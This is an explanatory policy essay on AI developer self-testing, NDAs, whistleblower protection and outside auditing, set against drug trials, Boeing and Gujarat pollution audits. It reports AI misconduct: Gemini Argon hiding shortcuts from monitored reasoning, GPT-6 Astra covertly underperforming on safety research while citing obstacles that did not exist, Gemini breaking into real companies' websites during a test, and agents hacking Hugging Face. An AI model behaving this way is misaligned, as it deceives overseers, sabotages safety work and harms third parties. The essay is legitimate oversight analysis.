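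Revisions can also give a company more to monitor. Google added a second type of threshold in April 2026, described in a later update to its post on the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). The warning about Argon's ability to evade oversight came from a threshold of this type.

A company that weakens a voluntary policy can affect the law without capturing a regulator, because legislators borrow from these policies. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes his original hope that, if political support was strong, voluntary policies would become the minimum for regulation. California's SB 53 partly fulfilled this hope, but it lets a large developer weaken its framework if it publishes a justification within 30 days.

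### What drug trials suggest

Drug companies have paid for tests of their own products for decades, so researchers can compare those tests with independent ones. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that made this comparison for drugs and medical devices.

Studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of all independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored studies would. The review found no clear difference in how often the two groups reported favourable results on side effects. The risk ratio was 1.37, but the uncertainty range of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to support a conclusion either way.

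The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Their extra favourable results must therefore have come from something those checks do not cover. A sponsor might compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival's, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Some of the gap could also be innocent, because companies may pay for large trials only when a drug already looks promising.

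Like the sponsors of drug trials, AI developers choose the design of their own tests, so a reader who checks only whether a test was carried out properly can miss bias in the design. Developers may have more room to choose than sponsors do, because a drug trial takes years, while a company can run many AI tests in a week.

The comparison with drug trials fits less well in other respects. AI companies sometimes gain from an alarming result, since a high score on a hacking test is also good advertising for the model. Drug regulators can demand the full trial data before a product goes on sale, but US regulators generally can't demand the equivalent for AI models. There are too few independent tests of the same AI models to calculate a risk ratio, so we can't assume that the bias in AI is also around 30%.

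### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people. In both cases a new flight-control system, MCAS, acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf.

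A 2020 investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a 2012 simulator test, and considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing knew about the result but kept using that assumption and did not tell the FAA. It later made MCAS much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not know about the change.

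Boeing made decisions similar to several of those in AI self-testing. It chose an assumption that made the system look safe, interpreted a worrying result by itself, and changed the product after part of the assessment was done. Its employees also had reason to keep quiet. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the delegated staff who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

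But Boeing had to meet standards that the FAA had written, and it could not sell the aircraft without the agency's approval. US frontier developers mostly write their own standards and need no such approval, so their self-testing has fewer checks than Boeing's did. Mistakes may also take longer to surface. Investigators recovered the flight recorders and traced both crashes to MCAS within months, but it might be impossible to establish that a model had helped someone plan an attack.

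Aviation also provides evidence in favour of company testing. The FAA had delegated certification work for decades, during which flying became far safer. Congress kept the practice after the crashes, but in December 2020 it required the FAA to approve the employees who do this work at large aircraft manufacturers and made it illegal for their supervisors to interfere with them. A similar rule for AI would protect safety staff from being overruled in secret, though it would not help if the tests were poor.

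### When companies publish bad news

Developers don't always choose the most flattering result, since their system cards contain a good deal of bad news. In May 2025, Anthropic used its own tests of Claude Opus 4 to justify stricter safeguards, which cost it money and inconvenienced some customers. Google and OpenAI have each disclosed something more embarrassing.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published when Google launched Argon in October 2026, describes the company's approach to the model's safety. Google disclosed that in one training run, it had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's longer report. Language about shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share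 of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model had learned to hide the behaviour, which is serious because Google reads its models' reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

Google also had fairly little to lose by admitting this. The run was small and did not contribute to any product, and the result supported Google's existing policy of not training models on what their reasoning shows.

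OpenAI disclosed a problem with GPT-6 Astra, a flagship product, although it had little to gain commercially from doing so. Its researchers noticed that when the model worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on making AI more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the tasks described as safety research and 16% on the others, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's monitoring systems had not flagged most of these sessions as misbehaviour. One of its researchers said there was no evidence that the model was acting strategically, and suggested that it found the tasks suspicious but did not want to refuse openly.

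A company that discloses one problem may not disclose another. In May 2026, five months before Google described its training error, Gemini guessed passwords and got into the websites of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). Google said the model had mistaken the sites for part of the test and had stopped each time, so the company did not count the episode as misalignment. Google had used its own definition to decide whether to tell the public. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that most of the other leading developers had already disclosed security lapses by then.

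When a company publishes damaging findings about its own model, it shows that its staff can sometimes release unwelcome results, but not how many others, if any, went unpublished. A system card that reports five such findings would look the same whether the developer had found five or fifty.

Medicine shows how large a share of unfavorable results can stay hidden. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles on antidepressants with the US drug regulator's records of 74 trials. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and the companies or researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36, journal articles reported only three as not positive, made 11 look positive, and left out 22 entirely. A doctor who read about those three might have taken them as a sign that the industry published its unfavorable results.

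Turner could count the missing trials because companies had to give the regulator their results whether or not they published them. No US agency holds a comparable record of safety tests on AI models.

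## Confidentiality agreements and dismissals

Without a public record of safety tests, outsiders often depend on employees and evaluators to tell them what a developer left out. In 2022, for example, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft denied this until a former OpenAI employee reported it, according to a letter that two Democrats in Congress, Warren and Trahan, sent to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Under some contracts, the people best placed to make such reports can lose money for doing so.

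### What each contract forbids

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) bars a person from revealing specified information, while a non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticizing a company, even when the criticism is based on public facts. Outside evaluators also accept confidentiality terms in exchange for access to a developer's models.

| | Who signs | What it forbids | Usual penalty | What the public may never learn |
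|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDA | Employees, contractors, business partners, sometimes public officials | Revealing specified information | Dismissal or a lawsuit | Unpublished test results and incidents |
| Non-disparagement agreement | Mostly departing employees | Criticising the company | Loss of severance pay or shares, or damages | What former insiders think of the company's conduct |
| Evaluator's confidentiality terms | Outside testers and their employers | Publishing protected material, or discussing it with unapproved people | Loss of access or a lawsuit | The evidence behind a finding, or the finding itself |

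Suppose a company publicly drops a safety promise. A former employee bound only by an NDA can call the decision reckless, because the decision is public, but one who has signed a non-disparagement agreement can't. If 40 of 100 former employees have serious concerns and 30 of them would normally speak up, such agreements could keep all 30 out of the debate. A legislator who doesn't know about the agreements may take the silence to mean that the staff were satisfied.

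Evaluators' terms can also restrict whom they talk to. Apollo Research, which is assessing OpenAI's models, may discuss confidential subjects only with authorised employees and must record formal conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The rule keeps rumours out of safety reports, but it could also exclude true warnings that nobody wrote down.

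### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to acknowledge that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the promise could lose the company equity they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars.

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Like the adults in Olson's account of lobbying, he would have borne the whole cost of an action that mostly benefited other people. OpenAI was also a private company, so employees could usually sell their equity only when the company arranged it. That gave OpenAI some power even over people whose equity it never cancelled.

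In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then reported that company documents bearing Altman's signature gave OpenAI broad power to cancel equity. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. The power could put pressure on employees even if OpenAI never used it, because an employee deciding whether to sign the agreement could not know that the company would never cancel their equity.

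OpenAI promised not to take away vested equity and released former employees from one-sided non-disparagement agreements. A contributor to *OpenAI Fallout*, a LessWrong forum discussion, questioned whether it had released everyone, since anyone still bound could not say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted how few people had publicly confirmed their release. It drew on an idea from internet companies. Some posted a notice that they had never received a secret government demand for customer data, which they could silently remove if they received one.

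In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reports that they asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns internally and publicly without retaliation. They also wanted an anonymous way to reach company boards and regulators. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because many of the risks they feared arose from conduct that was still legal.

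OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the SEC, the federal securities regulator. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its permission before giving information to federal regulators and to waive whistleblower rewards. In August a US senator asked OpenAI for records of changes to its NDAs and of employees' requests to make disclosures, according to Longterm Wiki. Because the SEC protects people who report possible violations of securities law, even a successful complaint would have done little for an employee worried about a dangerous model, unless the company had also misled investors about it.

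### Anthropic and Meta

Other AI companies have used similar clauses. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and that some agreements had not made clear whether people could disclose those terms. He said Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. That October Anthropic added to its safety policy that non-disparagement clauses would not prevent former staff from raising safety concerns or disclosing the clauses. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic is not known to have threatened vested equity, but secretly paying former staff not to criticize a company misleads the public in much the same way.

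Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook who signed it when she left in 2017. In March 2025, after she published the memoir *Careless People*, an arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it. Meta called the book false and defamatory, but the arbitrator did not decide whether her claims were true. She reportedly faced damages of $50,000 for each breach.

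The order did not stop Wynn-Williams's publisher from selling the book, which became a bestseller. In April 2025 she told a Senate subcommittee that Meta had helped China's AI development, which Meta denied. A former employee without a publisher or an invitation from Congress would have had far more trouble being heard.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Balesni had urged companies not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read, and Wang had signed a public call to slow AI development.

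The dismissals followed a leak investigation. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Security staff later asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal messages to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, to disappear, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

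All three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside, but they describe different reasons for their dismissals:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026).
- Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it.
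- Wang says OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she replied that the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake.

OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

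Nobody has publicly established what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, whether any secret reached Greenblatt, or who spoke to The Information. Greenblatt denies being the source. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. OpenAI says it keeps employment matters private, and a full explanation might also reveal the secret it wants to protect.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a company may punish only its critics for breaking a rule that many employees break. Korbak says disappearing messages are standard security practice in Silicon Valley. If so, the best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other staff who used them with outsiders but had not campaigned on safety. Equal treatment would support OpenAI's account, and leniency would support the researchers'.

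OpenAI has had similar disputes before. Leopold Aschenbrenner says the company fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to its board, a claim Mowshowitz finds credible. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. These cases make retaliation more plausible, but they don't establish why OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and Wang.

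Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but fear would be a sensible reaction to a rule with unclear limits. If employees don't know whether talking to an approved evaluator could get them fired, many will say less than the rules allow. The three asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

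They had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but on 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other assessors. The researchers objected that the terms fell well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Altman to tell them by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired others who raised safety concerns, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

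In their letter, the lawmakers also wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Casar had asked about the company's security earlier in the year, but OpenAI's reply of 31 August did not mention the warning. The lawmakers learned of it from the New York Times.

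### When officials sign the agreement

Data-centre developers often ask local officials to sign NDAs before revealing who will use a site or how much water and electricity it will need. These agreements bind people who are supposed to inform the public, and sometimes the legislators who have to vote on the project.

In Pima County, Arizona, officials signed an NDA over a proposed data centre called Project Blue. In June 2025 the county's elected supervisors approved the sale and rezoning of the land before the developer had publicly named the company that would use it. Local reporters then found Amazon Web Services named in an older county document. In August, after large public protests, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site, which the developer had wanted in order to get city water. Residents had much more information to use in their arguments by the second vote,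 though that was not the only thing that had changed.

Officials can hide the same facts without an NDA. In 2021 The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, sued to stop a newspaper from obtaining figures on Google's water use, which the city treated as a trade secret. It dropped the case the following year. The figures showed that Google's data centres had used more than a quarter of the city's water.

A company looking for land has a fair reason for some secrecy, since owners may raise their prices once they know the buyer is Google or Amazon. That reason mostly disappears once the company has an option to buy at a fixed price, and it never justifies hiding water use from the people who share the supply. Legislators in several US states have proposed restricting these NDAs. A rule that ended them a few months before any public vote would protect the land negotiations and give residents time to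 study the project.

### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws make it illegal to punish people for certain reports, but most cover only reports of lawbreaking. The table compares the main rules that could apply to an employee of an AI company.

| | Who has protection | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose work covers the most serious safety risks | Violations of SB 53, and specific and substantial dangers arising from a catastrophic risk |
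| New York labour law | Current and former employees, and some contractors | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety |
| EU rules | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending in Congress) | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | Violations of federal law, security weaknesses, and a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |

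An engineer at the developer whose internal report showed its new model helping with fraud in 11% of long conversations, up from 5%, might notice that the system card omits the figure and want to tell a regulator. Releasing the model breaks no law in California. SB 53 protects warnings about a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Thousands of small frauds don't meet that definition. Even if they did, the engineer might not have one of the safety jobs the law covers.

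Trade-secret law has the same gap. A 2016 federal statute gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report a suspected violation of law.

Protection under SB 53 also depends on who receives the report. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate. The fired OpenAI researchers might therefore be able to invoke it for concerns they raised internally, if these were about catastrophic risk, but probably not for messages to Greenblatt.

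A draft report by the California governor's expert group seemed to propose a narrower rule than the one the state adopted, protecting warnings about legal but dangerous conduct only if the company had violated its own policies. LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) strongly advised against this limit. Companies write those policies, so a developer could have reduced its employees' protection by promising less in them. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes the final law as a step forward that still does too little.

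The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It prevents companies from using contracts to take away people's right to report. If a worker shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. This would put more pressure on the company to produce its evidence in a case like that of the OpenAI researchers. But the directive protects reports of breaches, so it too offers weak protection when a danger is legal.

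The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would come closest to closing the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with bipartisan support in May 2025. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that employees would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. An OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face hack could probably have relied on the act. The engineer with the fraud figures would have a harder case, since a court might not regard fraud as a danger to public safety.

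Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill could fail to protect evaluators contracted to test frontier models and employees who report violations of state AI law. They add that unpaid outside testers would have no protection, although a company can cut off their accounts when they find something inconvenient. They also want Congress to say explicitly that taking away equity counts as retaliation, because a court might regard the value of shares in a private company as too speculative.

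In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill without a formal vote, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had also proposed similar protections in an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither measure passes before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, as Lau and colleagues note, but that need not hurt a bill with sponsors in both parties.

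### Confidentiality without silence

AI developers have good reasons to keep some secrets. A stolen model could give a hostile government dangerous abilities without the developer's safeguards. Espionage is also a practical worry. The dismissals at OpenAI came after police arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. A leak can also spread a dangerous technique. After The Information's report about Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worried publicly about starting an industry-wide race to build models that people can't monitor.

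NDAs also make some outside scrutiny possible. Few companies would show unreleased models to an evaluator who could repeat everything to a competitor. When Anthropic gave METR staff employee-like access in October 2026, it told its own employees they could share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Employees could then discuss a failed safety test with METR without guessing whether they were allowed to.

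A good rule would treat information about a model's dangers separately from information about how it was built. An employee could tell a regulator that a model had escaped its test environment, and how often, without explaining how the company trained it. If the regulator needed the technical details, it could receive them in confidence.

Employees should be able to report concerns without first winning a lawsuit. The bills before Congress would let whistleblowers defeat an NDA in court, but an employee deciding whether to speak may not know that the agreement is unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues cite a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, that sweeping NDAs discourage reporting for this reason.

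One recommendation is to copy the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which lets the agency penalise a company just for imposing an agreement that would stop people from reporting to the SEC. The SEC brought a record number of these cases in the 2024 financial year, one of which led to an $18 million penalty. Companies still write such agreements, but the rule puts legal risk on the company that drafts the contract as well as on the employee who has to decide whether to break it.

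A regulator may also ignore a warning. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) says the federal bill protects reports to supervisors, regulators and Congress, but this would not clearly protect someone who then went to a newspaper. The EU directive protects public disclosure if officials fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. A similar US rule would let companies keep most of their secrets while giving officials a deadline for acting on the dangerous ones.

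## Outside auditors and government inspectors

Outside auditors are assigned to look for problems, whereas whistleblowers can report only what they happen to see and may lose their jobs for it. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous checking of developers' practices and their safety and security claims by a third party with deep access to non-public information. In January 2026 they wrote that nothing meeting this definition yet existed. Since then, outside researchers have started working in Anthropic's and OpenAI's offices, and governments in Europe and the United States have begun to use powers that do not require a company's permission.

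### How a company can keep control of its own audit

Suppose the developer whose new model helped with fraud in 11% of long conversations hires an outside auditor. The developer can pick a firm known for lenient reports. Because the developer pays for the audit, the firm knows it could lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. The developer can hand over the finished model but withhold the internal report with the 11% figure. It can ask the auditor whether the new model is safer than the old one in short conversations, which it is. If the auditor finds the problem anyway, the developer may be able to cut that passage as confidential. Even if the passage stays in the report, the developer can still release the model unless a law or contract prevents it.

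The company needs only one of these powers to keep the figure from affecting anything. For example, an auditor that is well funded and free to publish will still miss the figure if the company doesn't let it see long conversations.

The best-known weakness of outside auditing is that auditors depend financially on the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed their frauds, as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. An AI assessor that refuses all payment still depends on the developer for access to unreleased models, and a developer that dislikes a report can deny the same assessor access next time.

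### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether auditors tell the truth about the companies that pay them comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat to change how factories were audited, and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their air and water pollution in three seasons of the year. The plants chose and paid the auditors. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Even so, a plant could reportedly buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000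 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
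- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end, the colleges also made unannounced checks at some of those plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
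| Repeat readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, while the repeat checks found that 59% broke it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants with the new rules, so better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain the result.

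Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's focus on extreme violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just over it, so honest reports mattered most to the worst polluters.

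The estimated effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on false reporting. A few control plants had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, though the researchers had reasons to think those readings were real. They also tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change.

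### Why the reforms needed each other

Suppose an AI audit firm has five clients, and each contract will bring it $500,000 in profit over the next few years. If a harsh report has a 40% chance of losing the client, it costs the firm $200,000 on average. If the firm softens the report and someone finds out, it loses all five clients, or $2.5 million. With a 2% chance of discovery, a soft report costs only $50,000 on average, so the firm has a financial reason to write one. With a 20% chance, a soft report costs $500,000 on average, so the firm is better off reporting honestly.

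Assigning auditors to clients would prevent a client from dropping an auditor for an honest report. But an assigned auditor paid a flat fee could take the money and skip the work if nobody checked it. If audits were rechecked but clients still chose their auditors, auditors would compete for clients who want lenient reports. And if the fee didn't cover a proper audit, even an honest firm would have to do a less thorough one.

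AI audits have almost none of the features of Gujarat's audit reform. Developers choose their assessors, no central pool pays them, and nobody routinely repeats the assessors' tests or rewards accuracy. METR comes closest to Gujarat's payment arrangement because it takes no money from frontier developers. But it says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and free tokens to use them.

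Copying the reforms would also be harder in AI. Two competent teams can test the same model in different ways and disagree, whereas teams measuring the same chimney can expect similar numbers. To catch a false report, a second team would have to use the same model version, tasks and number of attempts as the first. Repeating the test would still not show whether it was a poor choice. Gujarat also had a regulator that could close a plant, but most US AI audits are not backed by a regulator with similar power.

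### Four levels of assurance

A clean audit report means little unless readers know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; test access to several versions of a model, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that need skilled elicitation | $300,000–$600,000 |
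| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to a model's internals, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception using compromised monitoring equipment or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
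| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding would not cover a different model that the company uses internally without safeguards. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests and read its records, so it could catch a developer that ran five tests and published only the best result, but neither auditor could rule out deliberate deception by the company.

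Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They think AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if large investments are made soon, but they call both dates uncertain.

A trial by Google and AVERI, Brundage's organisation, illustrates some of the technical problems. It tested attestation, in which hardware produces cryptographic evidence of what software it is running. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), rebuilding a small Gemini model entirely from open-source components proved too much work, so some of Google's private code stayed in place and the auditors could not inspect all of it. Google's own services also signed and verified the evidence, so an outsider still had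 to trust Google. The extra computing cost was under 5%, and the larger expense was staff time for legal agreements and code review.

Brundage and colleagues would let the audited company pay for its audit at AAL-1 and AAL-2, the two levels available now, and would require someone else to pay only from AAL-3 upwards. AAL-2 auditors would, however, have to disclose their terms, avoid relying on one client and wait before moving between industry and audit jobs. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and could get more work if governments adopted the proposal. This financial interest is a reason to look for independent support for their claim that audits are urgent, but it doesn't explain why they describe the limits of cheap audits so plainly.

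### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits all six to hiring an outside auditor. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff laptops, desks and access to internal tools similar to those of its own risk teams. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

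| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |
| Funding | METR takes no money from frontier developers | OpenAI provides tools and computing power; METR takes no developer money | Each company hires its own auditor |
| Access | Most internal information, but not customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | Selected models, records and staff, with different terms for each assessor | No common terms |
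| Questions | Risks, incidents and safety practices | A scope agreed with OpenAI | Whether the company's controls work |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may say whether cuts were justified | OpenAI removes confidential information; Apollo may explain how cuts affect its conclusions | No common terms |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Allowed after redaction; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board |

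Anthropic gives METR far more freedom than its other evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluators. Groups in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval before publishing. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Only METR has reached the top tier. Anthropic withholds its model architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR keeps its evaluation team's work secret even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

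Early signs suggest that METR can publish inconvenient conclusions. In May 2026, before it had employee-level access, METR (2026) published its original review of an Anthropic risk report together with an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, so readers could see how and why its opinion had changed. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. A recent report on that subject worried researchers who fear that AI will soon be able to build more powerful AI by itself, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

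Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement. The number of people also differs. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people can't audit a frontier lab. He argued that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and would miss whatever they didn't reach.

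OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Altman promised assessors "employee-like access" in September, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team and chooses which staff they may speak to. None of the assessors can read employees' Slack messages. OpenAI says that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

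The four jobs also differ a good deal, as the agreements quoted by Mowshowitz make clear:

- Apollo has six people and four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may not demand cuts just because a finding is unfavourable.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward. It sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey.
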